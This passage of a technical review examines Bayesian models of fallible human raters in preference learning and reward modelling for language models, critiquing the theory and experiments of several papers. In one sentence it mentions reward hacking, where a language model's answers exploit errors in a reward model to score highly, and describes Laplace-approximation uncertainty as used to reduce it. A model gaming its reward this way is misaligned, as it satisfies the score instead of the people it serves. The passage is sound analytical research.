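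*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which includes the BARP work, reports that the model recovers individual biases spread evenly between −5 and 5 with a mean squared error below 0.3, which is accurate given that such biases have a variance of 8.3. IMDB-WIKI-SbS, a dataset in which workers judged which of two photographed people was older, also provides some evidence. Workers whom BARP estimated to be biased toward seeing men as older made more mistakes when a woman was older than the man beside her, but not when both faces were of the same sex.

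BARP can't identify a bias that all raters share, though. Raising the reward of every long answer by 1 and lowering every b_s by 1 leaves the likelihood unchanged. The comparisons therefore show which raters like length more than others do, but not whether the average rater likes it too much. Separating a shared bias from real quality requires an extra assumption, and BARP assumes that the groups don't differ systematically in true quality. This was true in its simulations because both groups' scores came from the same distribution. The assumption is reasonable for photographs of men and women of matched ages, but it may well be false for long and short answers, because a longer answer can be more complete.

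Newer work has done little about this. Shejole and colleagues deliberately leave position and other irrelevant factors out of their 2026 model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* still describes evaluators' biases in crowdsourced comparisons as understudied.

### Allowing for a shared bias in the loss

The two-parameter model can include the shared bias as another unknown. Give b a normal prior with mean zero and covariance B, and replace the link between θ and the raters' weights with

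Σₛ (λ_s²/2)‖w_s − θ − b‖² + ½ bᵀB⁻¹b.

With unlimited raters, the data then determine θ + b exactly, and the priors determine how that sum is split between θ and b. If the prior variance is 1 for the true weight on length and 9 for the shared bias, an apparent weight of 1 gives an estimate of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.95. The posterior now leaves it uncertain whether length is good. For accuracy, where a common bias is less plausible, the developer can set a small variance in B, which keeps the estimate close to the apparent weight.

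It's better to fit a weight for length, and then shrink or remove it when scoring answers, than to leave length out of the features. If length is left out and the more accurate answer is always longer by the same amount, the weight on accuracy includes the whole length bias and rises from 2 to 3.

Numerical scores can help separate θ from b, but only if the scores don't have the same bias. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, begin with a common model in which a score is the true reward plus an unknown constant bias plus noise. We can't recover the true reward from such scores, or even identify the best option if the bias is large enough for an inferior one. In their own model, people can distort rewards but keep their order. In their main example, a person with extreme tastes reports r² on average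 instead of r. True rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64, so two equal gaps of 0.3 become 0.21 and 0.39.

Ji and colleagues obtain a better guarantee for learning from comparisons than from scores when the scores are extremely distorted. The provable advantage disappears when they assume equally strong bias and uncertainty in the comparisons. The theoretical case for comparisons therefore depends on the assumption that people are less biased when they compare than when they rate, which the theory can't test.

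### One true reward for everyone

With a single θ, these models treat differences in taste as unreliability. Suppose 100 raters are equally careful, but 80 want detailed answers (a weight of +1 on length) and 20 want short ones (a weight of −1). The scaled model with one β per rater gives the 80 a β of 1 and reverses the votes of the 20, who get a β of −1. If the model forbids negative β, the 20 get zero and have no influence. If each rater has her own weights, θ settles at 0.6, and the spread around it makes every rater look poorly informed, with λ = 1.25. The clicks alone can't rule out 80 honest raters and 20 saboteurs, who could have produced the same data.

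Fitting a reward model without the raters' identities avoids calling anyone incompetent, but the fit still combines their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" for any influence on the choices that the reward model doesn't receive as an input, including who the rater is, which instructions she had and how her day was going. They prove that if each option has its own score, pairs are drawn uniformly and data are unlimited, a regularised Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others.

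Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, so A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for an average of 70%, so the fit ranks B first. Without C, which nobody ranks first, the fit would rank A first. This also gives raters a reason to lie. If A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and the fit ranks A first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point to this incentive as a weakness of RLHF.

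Pooling can also lose the strength of preferences. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from mostly well-off students, who slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The assistant stops mentioning the grant, which hurts the few who need it. If 80% of students gain 0.1 from leaving the grant out and 20% lose 5, students lose 0.92 on average, so the assistant should mention it.

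Whether the fit gives the same result depends on how carefully the students choose. With β = 1, the well-off students choose almost at random, and only 42% of all clicks favour leaving the grant out. With β = 10, 58% do, and the fit drops the grant. As β grows, a pooled fit approaches a majority vote, in which a slight preference counts as much as a strong one, so more careful raters can make the pooled estimate worse.

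One fix, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, is to estimate a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single number, so a wide distribution signals a possible conflict. Another is to record who made each choice and fit separate rewards for groups of raters. With either method, someone still has to decide whose reward should count.

### Pairs that carry no information

The remark by Agnihotri and colleagues that the options reflect the expert's policy contradicts their own formula for the posterior. The formula multiplies the probability of each choice by the probabilities of the two options, P(a) and P(b), written without θ. If the remark were right, these would be P(a | θ) and P(b | θ), and each row would add

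−log P(aₙ | θ) − log P(bₙ | θ)

to the loss. Their loss contains no such terms and treats the options' probability as a constant. The remark would fit the earlier setting of Hao and colleagues, where the expert picks the actions, and may be left over from it.

The missing terms could matter a lot. Suppose every option has a feature value of 0 or 1, and an expert who assembles the pairs includes an option with value 1 with probability σ(θ). If 30 of the 40 options in 20 pairs have value 1, those counts alone give an estimate for θ of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, with twice the information of 20 choices that split 15 to 5. Leaving the terms out then wastes information but doesn't bias the estimate, because the probability of each click given the pair is still correct. The same holds when an algorithm picks each pair based on earlier answers. Including the terms when the pairs were drawn at random would be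 worse, since the estimate of θ would then depend on an accident of sampling.

Bias does arise when the developer uses the clicks to choose which rows to keep. A developer might keep only the pairs on which two raters agree. If each rater's log-odds of picking the better answer are 1, each picks it 73% of the time. They agree on the better answer in 53% of pairs and on the worse one in 7%, so the better answer wins in 88% of the pairs that remain, which is log-odds of 2. Keeping only pairs on which k such raters agree multiplies the log-odds by k. This filtering makes the raters look more reliable, and the differences in reward look larger, than they are.

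Letting raters skip questions has a similar effect. In the reading-difficulty data, workers could answer that they couldn't decide. If raters do this mostly for close pairs, deleting those rows makes the remaining choices look too decisive and removes the close calls that would best determine the relative weights. Keeping the skipped pairs as ties, with a tie margin like the one in *E3mo-Bench*, avoids this.

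### Raters who don't change

The method assumes that one w and one β describe the rater for the whole file. Suppose a rater starts with βw = 2 but tires, and it falls to 0.5 halfway through. She picks the higher option 88% of the time at first and 62% later. Over 20 pairs, she picks it about 15 times, as would a steady rater with βw = 1.10. The fit is a fair average of her work but describes neither half. If the first half was about the heart and the second about skin, her fatigue also distorts the weights, as the cardiologist's uneven expertise does. Showing the questions in random order prevents this distortion.

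A change in w is more serious. A rater may learn halfway through that polished answers are often wrong, and move from (0.5, 2) to (2, 1). A constant w converges to a compromise that she never held, and the posterior narrows around it. One repair splits the file into blocks in time order, gives each block its own weights w_t, and adds a penalty for changes between neighbouring blocks,

Σₜ ‖w_t − w_(t−1)‖² / (2τ²),

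where τ is the typical change from one block to the next. The link to θ should then use the last block if her judgment has improved, or the first if she has grown tired and careless about content.

There is little evidence on drift. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were still learning, but each simulated person stayed at one stage of learning while producing the data. Bugakova and colleagues criticise an earlier method for discarding every answer from a biased worker, since some workers are biased only when they are confused or tired. FactorBT keeps those answers, but its q_s is constant too, so it treats a worker's answers as equally reliable whether the worker was fresh or tired.

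## How well does the method work in theory and in experiments?

Agnihotri and colleagues designed the two-parameter rater model for an agent that learns while it acts. The agent starts with a set of comparisons from a fallible rater. In each round it picks one of K options, such as possible answers to show a user, and receives a noisy score with mean a·θ. Their algorithm, warmPref-PS, uses the comparisons to compute a starting posterior for Thompson sampling, then updates the posterior after each new score.

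The usual measure of its performance is regret, the total reward lost by not always picking the best option a*. Over T rounds,

regret = Σₜ E[a*·θ − Rₜ],

where Rₜ is the score in round t and the expectation averages over the prior, the datasets and the agent's random draws. If medical answers A and B are the only options, with rewards of 2.0 and 1.6, each pick of B costs 0.4. An agent that picks at random loses 20 over a hundred rounds, and one that already knows A is better loses nothing.

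### How many comparisons identify the best option?

For two options and a perfectly knowledgeable rater (λ → ∞), Agnihotri and colleagues state that the comparisons identify the better option with probability at least 1 − ε if their number N satisfies

N > ln[(1/ε − 1)(1/Φ(x) − 1)] / (βΔ).

Here Δ is the true reward gap, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and x is the prior mean of the gap divided by its prior standard deviation. With a neutral prior, x = 0 and the second factor in the logarithm is 1, so for ε = 0.05 the numerator is ln 19 ≈ 2.94. The rater with the true weights and β = 10 has βΔ = 4 on A and B, so one comparison is enough. The tired specialist has βΔ = 0.2 and needs 15 comparisons. That number falls to 7 if the prior favours the right answer by one standard deviation, and rises to 24 if it favours the wrong answer by the same amount.

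Fifteen comparisons are too few, since Xing's lower bound for the same specialist and error rate was 82. The discrepancy comes from the proof, which raises the probability of choosing the better option in one comparison to the power N, and so assumes that all N comparisons come out the same way. The specialist would pick A fifteen times in a row about once in 8,000 attempts.

If the size of the gap is known and only its sign is in doubt, the correct posterior odds are

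prior odds × exp(βΔ × (choices for A − choices for B)).

The formula therefore gives the lead that A needs, not the number of comparisons. The specialist picks A 55% of the time, so A's lead grows by about one every ten comparisons and takes about 150 comparisons on average to reach 15. The table shows how the error depends on the rater.

| β × gap | N from the formula | Chance that the majority of N choices is right | Comparisons needed for a 95% chance |
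|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 98% | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 82% | 11 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 65% | about 270 |

Halving a small gap doubles the formula's answer but quadruples the number of comparisons that a majority vote really needs.

The assumption that λ is infinite also matters. With one feature, a standard normal prior and λ = 1, the rater's own weight has the wrong sign a quarter of the time, so no number of her comparisons can identify the better option with 95% probability.

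For K options, the theorem requires

N > [ln K + (k − 1) ln ln K] / (μ²ε),

where μ is the probability of drawing the rarest option and k is the two-option number for the hardest pair, computed with a stricter error rate. With ten equally likely options, ε = 0.05, a neutral prior and βΔ = 1 for the closest pair, k is 8.3 and the formula gives about 17,000 comparisons. Even with k = 1 it gives 4,600.

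Most of this comes from a loose proof. The proof requires the dataset to contain every pair k times, although two poor options never need to be compared with each other. It also uses Markov's inequality, which multiplies the expected number of comparisons by 1/ε. A direct calculation shows that 337 comparisons include all 45 pairs at least once with 95% probability. This looseness usually more than makes up for the mistake about unanimous choices, but not when the best two options are nearly tied. The experiments use 20 comparisons, which is too few for the theorem's guarantee to apply.

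### The regret bound

The main theorem relies on a shortlist. It contains every option that the rater preferred to another at least once, plus every option that never came up. If f₁ bounds the chance that the best option is missing from the shortlist, and f₂ bounds the shortlist's expected length, then

regret ≤ √(T f₂ (ln f₂ + f₁ ln(K/f₁))) + 2√(2 ln K) (T f̃₁ + 1),

where f̃₁ = f₁ − 1/T. The first term is the cost of finding the best option on the shortlist. The second covers the case where it isn't there, which can cost reward in every round and so grows linearly with T.

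The linear term is small only if f̃₁ is not much larger than 1/T. For a good rater, f̃₁ is mainly the chance that the best option never appeared in the comparisons, which is at most (1 − μ)^(2N). With ten equally likely options and 20 comparisons, this is 1.5%, so the second term is 10.6 for a hundred rounds but about 640 for ten thousand. With 44 comparisons, the second term for ten thousand rounds would fall to about 8. The number of comparisons needed to keep this term small therefore grows only with the logarithm of T.

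The first term has a more serious problem. A perfect rater who compares every pair prefers each option except the worst to some other option, so the shortlist grows to K − 1 options. Agnihotri and colleagues argue instead that f₂ shrinks towards 1 as the rater and the dataset improve, which would leave the regret constant. Their proof wrongly requires a poor option to win all N comparisons to get onto the shortlist, when one win is enough. With ten options, T = 100 and β = 100, their formula gives an expected length of 0.87, although any shortlist must contain at least one option.

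With the default experiment's settings, the formula in the main text gives f₂ = 10, which means that the shortlist rules nothing out, and the whole bound is about 60. The same general theorem, from Hao and colleagues, gives √(T K ln K) = 48 without any offline data. The appendix version of f₂ is 2.4, but a direct calculation for a perfect rater gives an average shortlist of 7.3 options.

Regret should still be nearly constant when λ is infinite and comparisons are plentiful, because the posterior then concentrates on the best option before the first round. The theorem does not establish how quickly regret approaches that limit. It also assumes exact posterior samples, whereas the experiments use perturbed MAP sampling.

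### What the bandit experiments found

The bandit study uses only synthetic data. By default there are ten options with four features, 20 comparisons, λ = 100, β = 10 and 100 rounds. Agnihotri and colleagues average the results over five runs. They compare warmPref-PS with two posterior-sampling methods that ignore the comparisons, plain posterior sampling and the standard LinTS algorithm.

Regret fell as λ, β or the number of comparisons rose, and five comparisons from a rater with β = 5 cut it by 25 to 50%. Such a large effect is plausible because each comparison can provide up to one bit of information, and identifying one of ten equally likely options takes 3.3 bits.

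A further test varied the number of features and the correlation between options. With five features and a correlation of 0.8, cumulative regret was 34.77 ± 2.94 for warmPref-PS, 64.21 ± 1.57 for plain posterior sampling and 59.55 ± 1.35 for LinTS. With two features and a correlation of 0.1, warmPref-PS had about the same advantage, with regret of 32.65 compared with 58.21 for plain posterior sampling and 53.23 for LinTS.

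The results against these two baselines show, unsurprisingly, that using the comparisons works better than discarding them. A third baseline does use them, starting from direct preference optimization (DPO) and then updating an inferred reward online. DPO trains a policy on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function. But this baseline picks a random option in 16% of rounds and never reduces that rate, so its regret keeps growing after it has found the best option.

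A more informative baseline would start the same online algorithm from the posterior of an ordinary Bayesian logistic regression, fitted to the same clicks with no separate w for the rater's weights. The study defines no such baseline. At λ = 100 it would hardly differ from warmPref-PS anyway, because the rater's weights are typically within 0.01 of the true ones. The default experiment therefore tests the value of comparisons from a well-informed rater, but provides little evidence about the value of modelling λ.

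Running the exact Pólya–Gamma sampler alongside the perturbed fits would also show how much of the remaining regret of about 35 comes from the approximation.

An appendix extends the algorithm so that the agent can pay for new comparisons during the online phase. The agent asks the original rater to compare its top two options whenever their estimated rewards differ by less than a threshold. The paper leaves the choice of threshold to later analysis. The rule uses the gap in a single posterior sample, not the uncertainty about that gap, so the agent can spend money comparing options that are already known to be tied.

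### Robustness, mostly to harmless mistakes

The bandit study includes three robustness tests, and warmPref-PS beat its baselines in all of them.

One experiment replaced the logistic rater with a greedy one, who always prefers the option with the higher reward under w. This departs only mildly from the algorithm's assumed rater, who has β = 10 and already chooses the better option 98% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.4.

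Another experiment ran the algorithm with a wrong λ or β. Performance got worse as the error grew, but the algorithm still beat the baselines. The true λ in this test was 1,000, so the rater was almost perfectly informed. With such a rater, setting λ too low only wastes information, and setting it too high does no harm.

Trusting a misinformed rater is the dangerous mistake. Suppose the polish lover, with weights of (0.5, 2), supplies unlimited comparisons, and the agent assumes λ = 100 when it chooses between A and B. The agent initially estimates rewards of about 0.85 for A and 1.8 for B, with a standard deviation of less than 0.01 for the gap, so it picks B. B's scores average 1.6, which gradually lowers the estimates to 0.72 for A and 1.6 for B. B still looks far better, so the agent never tries A. It loses 40 over a hundred rounds, twice as much as an agent that picks at random.

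With λ = 1 and the same file, A has a 19% chance of being picked first, so the agent soon gets scores for both answers and can discover the rater's error. This is the strongest practical argument for modelling λ, and an experiment with a true λ of 1 and an assumed λ of 100 would have tested it directly.

The last test estimated β from the data, with λ set to 10,000. Regret was higher than with the true β but lower than with plain posterior sampling. Neither estimator can recover β from such comparisons, so the result is better evidence that the algorithm tolerates a wrong β than that the estimators work. For a perfectly knowledgeable rater, this tolerance makes sense because the ranking of options depends only weakly on β.

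### Comparing whole sequences of actions

Agnihotri and colleagues published the follow-up paper in May 2026 in the proceedings of AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning. It moves from single picks to sequences of actions whose consequences are also uncertain. Its algorithm is Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL). In each episode, PSPL draws two samples of the reward weights and the environment's dynamics, works out the best policy for each sample, runs both policies and asks the rater which sequence she prefers. The paper measures performance by simple regret, the expected shortfall of the policy that PSPL returns at the end, so mistakes along the way don't count.

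Agnihotri and colleagues give a bound on simple regret that falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes, and exponentially with the number of offline comparisons. This bound can't hold for a rater with limited knowledge. PSPL's model attributes the offline and online comparisons to the same w, and PSPL, unlike the bandit agent, receives no numerical scores, so it never gets any data about the difference between w and θ.

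Consider an example with two options whose feature values are 1 and 0, a standard normal prior on the single weight, and λ = 1. Even after unlimited comparisons, the algorithm can do no better than choose by the sign of the rater's weight. Its expected simple regret is then 0.12, compared with 0.40 for picking at random.

The proof doesn't account for this because it bounds the error in the sampled dynamics but omits the difference between the sampled reward and the true one. A lemma about the rater's mistakes also has a sign reversed. As printed, its bound on her error rate shrinks as λ falls, so a rater who knows less appears more reliable. The sign is correct in the derivation leading up to the lemma.

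The simulations use two standard test problems. In RiverSwim, an agent can drift downstream to a small reward or struggle upstream to a large one. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. With 1,000 offline comparisons, λ = 50 and β = 10, PSPL had lower regret than both of its main competitors. One of them, logistic preference-based reinforcement learning, received no offline data because its authors don't specify how to include any. The other, Dueling Posterior Sampling, started from the same data as PSPL, so it is the fairer comparison. As in the bandit study, regret fell with higher λ, higher β and more comparisons. Each result is an average of five runs.

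The appendix repeats the robustness tests. PSPL outperformed its competitors with greedy raters at λ = 10 and λ = 1,000, and when it was given a wrong value for λ or β. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from this that λ needn't be estimated exactly. But the test with a wrong λ again used a true λ of 1,000, and with no scores to check the rater against, excessive trust in the rater should be even harder to correct here than in the bandit problem.

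### Images and a simulated judge

The trajectory paper also contains the two studies' only experiment with human preferences. It uses Pick-a-Pic, a collection of more than 500,000 comparisons between pairs of images generated from text prompts. Agnihotri and colleagues used 50,000 of these comparisons for the starting posterior. They treated the 50 steps in which an image generator turns noise into a picture as a sequence of actions, and summed three features over the steps: how well the final picture matches the prompt, how much noise the generator predicts at each step, and the step's position in the sequence.

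The third feature has the same total for every image because every sequence has 50 steps. Its difference is zero in every pair, so the comparisons provide no information about its weight. This weight does not affect how the images are ranked, but the linear reward has only two other features with which to model people's preferences.

People supplied only the offline labels. During the online phase, a simulated rater with infinite λ and β answered the questions using a fixed score, weighted 70% towards a model trained to predict human preferences between images and 30% towards a model of aesthetic quality. The same score was also used to grade the final images, so the experiment shows that PSPL can learn that score, but not that people would prefer the results. The model also treats the 50,000 human choices and the simulated answers as coming from a single rater, although the two sources differ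 by design.

On this measure, PSPL's sample images scored higher than those of Dueling Posterior Sampling over five runs. PSPL took 3.73 hours to train on average, compared with 3.52 hours for Dueling Posterior Sampling. The researchers shrank the training images to 128 × 128 pixels and trained separately for each cluster of prompts. They say in the paper's checklist that they will release the code later.

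### What low regret doesn't measure

Both studies judge the method by the reward it earns. An agent can earn a high reward even if its posterior is much too narrow, as long as the posterior is centred on good options. The trajectory paper gives some evidence of this, because its best-performing refit settings make the posterior samples too concentrated.

Neither study reports a test of whether the stated uncertainty is accurate, although their simulators already generate everything required for one. One could draw θ from the prior, simulate a rater and a dataset, compute a 90% interval for each weight, and repeat this a few hundred times. If the method works, about 90% of the intervals should contain the true weight.

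The two studies also don't report how close the estimates of β came to the true values, which the simulations set in advance, and they don't estimate λ. Neither study fits β and λ to identified people.

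## How does this carry over to reward models for language models?

A reward model for a language model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. Developers usually train it by minimising

Σₙ −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)).

Reward models for language models use the pairwise loss with a network in place of the linear reward and β = 1 for every rater. The loss has no explicit prior, but starting from a pretrained model and penalising large parameters (weight decay) have some of the same effect.

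If all raters are equally careful, fixing β at 1 only sets the unit of reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the standard model assumes identical raters and describes giving each rater a separate β as a common extension. Without separate values, a click from the tired specialist counts as much as one from a rested colleague. The standard fit also returns a single reward function with no measure of uncertainty.

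### Freezing the network

The last step in most reward models is linear. The network processes the prompt and answer, and the reward is a weighted sum of the activations of its last hidden layer. If we freeze everything before that step, the activations are the feature vector a and the final weights are w. All the earlier methods then apply, including separate weights for each rater.

The number of features makes the prior essential. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, whose last hidden layer has 3,584 activations, and held back 5,402 comparisons for testing. Refitting the final weights on those comparisons would mean 0.66 features per comparison. The separation threshold for normally distributed features is at most one half, so without a prior the estimate would very likely be infinite. The prior also has to be narrow. If a typical pair differs by one unit in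 every feature, keeping the variance of the log-odds near 3 requires a prior variance of about 0.0008 per weight. The computation is manageable, since the covariance matrix takes up about 100 megabytes.

λ is harder to interpret for such features. In the rater model, errors are equally large in every feature, but a network doesn't have one feature for accuracy and one for polish. If a change in polish moves fifty activations by one unit each and a change in accuracy moves only two, the same λ implies 25 times as much error variance for polish, which nobody chose to assume.

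The comparisons used to fit the final weights should also be ones the network was not trained on. A network that has memorised its training labels produces features that separate them perfectly, and reusing those labels counts the same evidence twice.

### When the features are trained too

Training the features along with the weights makes the loss non-convex, so different runs can end at different minima. A prior on the final weights alone also stops working, for the same reason that fitting β jointly failed. Doubling every activation and halving every final weight leaves all rewards unchanged but cuts the squared penalty to a quarter, and further rescaling can remove almost all of it.

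Uncertainty also becomes harder to measure. A posterior for the last layer treats the features as known. If the network gives an unfamiliar answer activations much like those of familiar answers, the posterior will be confident about its reward even though no rater has judged an answer like it. Perturbed MAP sampling would also account for uncertainty in the features, but each sample requires retraining the network. Training an ensemble of separate reward models is a similar method that requires less computation, but Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, object that the link between ensembles and uncertainty in human preferences remains largely unexplained.

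Another option is to make the network linear locally. Near the fitted parameters φ̂,

r(answer; φ) ≈ r(answer; φ̂) + g(answer)·(φ − φ̂),

where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the parameters. The gradients now act as features, and the Laplace approximation gives a variance for every reward gap. A matrix for eight billion parameters is out of the question, so in 2024 Yang and colleagues applied the approximation to low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train in place of the full network. They used the resulting uncertainty to reduce reward hacking, in which answers exploit errors in the reward model to get high scores. Their posterior describes uncertainty around one fitted network, not the other minima, and it has no separate parameters for the raters.

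### Where recent methods put the prior

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MaPPO*, take their prior knowledge from another reward model. Their method modifies DPO, in which the language model itself supplies the reward. An answer's implied reward is r = k log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the model gives the answer, π_ref is that probability before training and k is a constant. (Papers on DPO call this constant β, but it has nothing to do with the rater.) MaPPO's loss for one comparison is

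−log σ(r(preferred) − Δ r(rejected)),

where Δ is the difference between the scores that a pretrained reward model gives the two answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Δ = 1 this is ordinary DPO. In one of the paper's examples, two correct solutions to an arithmetic problem score 0.95 and 0.91, so Δ is 0.04 and training hardly pushes the rejected solution down.

MaPPO addresses a known fault in DPO, which can widen the gap in likelihood between two answers while making both less likely. In the paper's example, DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred answer from −14.3 to −121.5, whereas MaPPO raised it to −10.4.

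The derivation doesn't work as a MAP estimate, however. The printed prior is

(e^r(preferred) + e^(Δ r(rejected))) / (e^r(preferred) + e^r(rejected)),

and multiplying the likelihood by it doesn't give the loss above. Multiplying by its inverse does. Either version depends on which answer won, so it can't be a belief held before seeing the choice. The method is better understood as DPO with a weight on the rejected answer. Rater reliability doesn't enter at all, and the labels came from reward models rather than people. Human labels would sometimes contradict the scores and make Δ negative, in which case the loss would push the rejected answer up.

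The gains were often large. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against those of a reference model, MaPPO raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 18.2% to 30.6%. With multi-round training, the rate rose from 17.1% to 33.3%. Lan and colleagues call the second improvement an absolute gain of 94.3%, but that is the relative gain, and the absolute gain is 16 percentage points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 45.5% to 59.2%, but the 3B version fell slightly with multi-round training. The scores may help because they indicate how much better one answer is than the other.

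Xu and colleagues put a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior on the probability that an option beats an average one. In the loss, this prior acts like *a* fictitious wins and *b* fictitious losses against an average opponent. A neural network predicts *a* and *b* for each option and is meant to give sharper priors to options that raters have compared more often. The policy then maximises the average reward over the worst outcomes instead of all outcomes, so it avoids options whose reward is uncertain.

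The network learns this prior from the same comparisons that enter the likelihood, which risks counting them twice. Suppose an option wins 15 of 20 comparisons against average opponents. With a uniform prior, its estimated reward is 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.48. If the learned prior already included this record, the estimate would be 1.04 with a standard deviation of only 0.35.

An ablation with a simulated walking robot suggests that the learned prior still helps. The robot spent 21.8 ± 3.9 time steps per episode in a risky region with the learned prior and 44.4 ± 7.9 with a uniform one. In the language-model test, Xu and colleagues used 280 prompts from 14 categories of harm, with GPT-4o as the judge, and they report fewer harmful answers than with standard RLHF. Their model attributes uncertainty to a shortage of comparisons, not to the raters, so a harmful answer judged by many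 misinformed raters would count as well understood.

### Shrinking each rater towards the average

PEBS is the closest of the three to the two-parameter rater model, but it uses ratings from 0 to 100 instead of comparisons. Rater j's score for an answer is

score = α_j r + b_j + noise,

where r comes from a fixed reward model, the slope α_j says how many points the rater gives per unit of reward, and the offset b_j is a personal baseline. Raj fits a line for each rater and then moves its slope towards the population average, keeping a share

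ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

of the rater's own estimate. Here τ² is the variance of true slopes across raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's slope. The offset gets the same treatment. If ten ratings make V equal to τ², a rater with ten ratings keeps half of her own estimate and one with forty keeps 80%. This is the shrinkage that a normal prior produces, with the width of the prior estimated from the raters themselves.

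The slope does not measure reliability. A rater who uses the whole scale has a steep slope even if her scores are noisy, and PEBS assumes the same noise variance for every rater.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 raters from PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people from 75 countries. The typical error in predicting a held-out score was 25.5 points with one line for all raters, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.3 with separate lines and shrinkage, which is 8.6% lower than with the common line. Shrinkage beat the common line when there were at least five ratings per rater but did worse at around three. Without shrinkage, separate lines needed twenty ratings per rater to match the common line.

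Most of that gain can't carry over to comparisons, because it comes from shrinking the offsets, which cancel when two answers are compared. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, while shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. When every slope is positive, PEBS can't change which of two answers scores higher, and the share of correctly predicted preferences stayed at 68.3%. On MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons, the error fell by only 0.5%. A formula that had predicted the gains on four rating datasets to within 0.2 points had forecast a reduction of 18%.

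### Who gave which answer?

Per-rater estimates require a dataset that records who made each choice.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Labels per rater | Identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 26,876 | 1,391 | about 19 | yes |
| MultiPref | 10,461, each with several labels | 227 | at least 92 on average | yes |
| HelpSteer2, disagreement set | 11,824, each with several labels | not recorded | unknown | no |
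| UltraFeedback-based sets | not applicable | not recorded | unknown | no |

The number of pairs per annotator varies widely around these averages, and some MultiPref annotators labelled very few. Demographic data can't replace rater identities either. Raj tested six characteristics of PRISM's raters, and only gender was statistically significantly associated with their offsets, explaining under 2% of the variance.

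Raters disagree a lot. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 20 to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets may have wrong or inconsistent labels. Two raters who err independently agree on 68% of pairs if each has a 20% error rate, and on 52% if each has a 40% error rate. These errors needn't come from carelessness, because in the Bradley–Terry model a rater with β = 1 prefers the worse answer 27% of the time when the answers differ by one unit of reward.

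*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes answer without having a preference, or form one because the task asks for it, and that the field has no tools yet for telling how much this affects a given answer. A rater model with β near zero can represent random answers, but not preferences created by the wording of the task, since those answers may be perfectly consistent.

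### Learning reliability during training

Cao and colleagues bring the Crowd-BT model into DPO and similar methods, with the language model's implied rewards in place of item rewards and η_k as the probability that annotator k reports the true preference. If the current model gives the reported preference a probability of p, the probability that the label is correct is

c = p η_k / (p η_k + (1 − p)(1 − η_k)).

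Training then uses the label with weight c and the opposite label with weight 1 − c, and moves η_k towards the average c of that annotator's labels. η_k starts at 0.9, but no prior keeps it near that value.

Suppose an annotator with η = 0.9 reports a preference that the model gives a 10% chance. Then c is 0.5, and the pull on the reward gap falls from 0.9 in the ordinary loss to 0.4. At a 2% chance it falls from 0.98 to 0.14. As long as η_k is above one half, c exceeds p, so the pull is weaker than in the ordinary loss but still toward the reported label, although Cao and colleagues describe training as turning against labels with low c.

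On MultiPref, with a separate η for each of the 227 annotators, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. But the method did just as well on the UltraFeedback-based datasets, where all labels had to share a single η and DPO's win rate rose by 3.3 points for Llama and 7.0 for Mistral. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from tolerating wrong labels in general rather than from estimating each annotator's reliability. Training on MultiPref with one shared η would separate the two effects.

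The gain over DPO shrank from 7.0 points to between 1.6 and 4.9 when Cao and colleagues changed either the starting value of η or the speed of its updates.

The estimates of each rater's reliability, η_k, provably converge to the true values if the language model's preference probabilities are already exactly right. In practice, the model learns from the same annotators it then scores, so raters who share the majority's bias look reliable.

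In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate annotators' reliability before training, using only repeated labels. For each annotator, they fit a table that gives the probability of answering "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible true answer. An EM algorithm estimates the tables and the true answers together. They put no prior on the tables, and the estimates for annotators with few labels were unstable.

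The method then drops inferred ties and gives the remaining pairs more weight when reliable annotators agree. These weights vary little. A unanimous pair gets 0.88, a 3-to-2 vote among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51, and an even split gets 0.50.

On MultiPref with Llama-3-8B, using reliability estimates to relabel the pairs and agreement to weight them raised the win rate on Arena-Hard to 46.6%, from 43.7% for DPO on equally weighted votes. The win rate was 42.5% without the reliability estimates and 45.4% without the agreement weights, so the new labels matter more than the weights. The new labels also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, which removed many contested pairs. A simpler filter, which dropped the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence, reached 45.2%, about half of the improvement.

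HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each label position in the record as one rater. Win rates mostly improved there too, but the improvement is hard to attribute to knowledge about individual raters, because one position may combine labels from many people.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) goes further and gives every comparison its own reliability w between 0 and 1. The probability of the observed label becomes

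½ + (w − ½)m,

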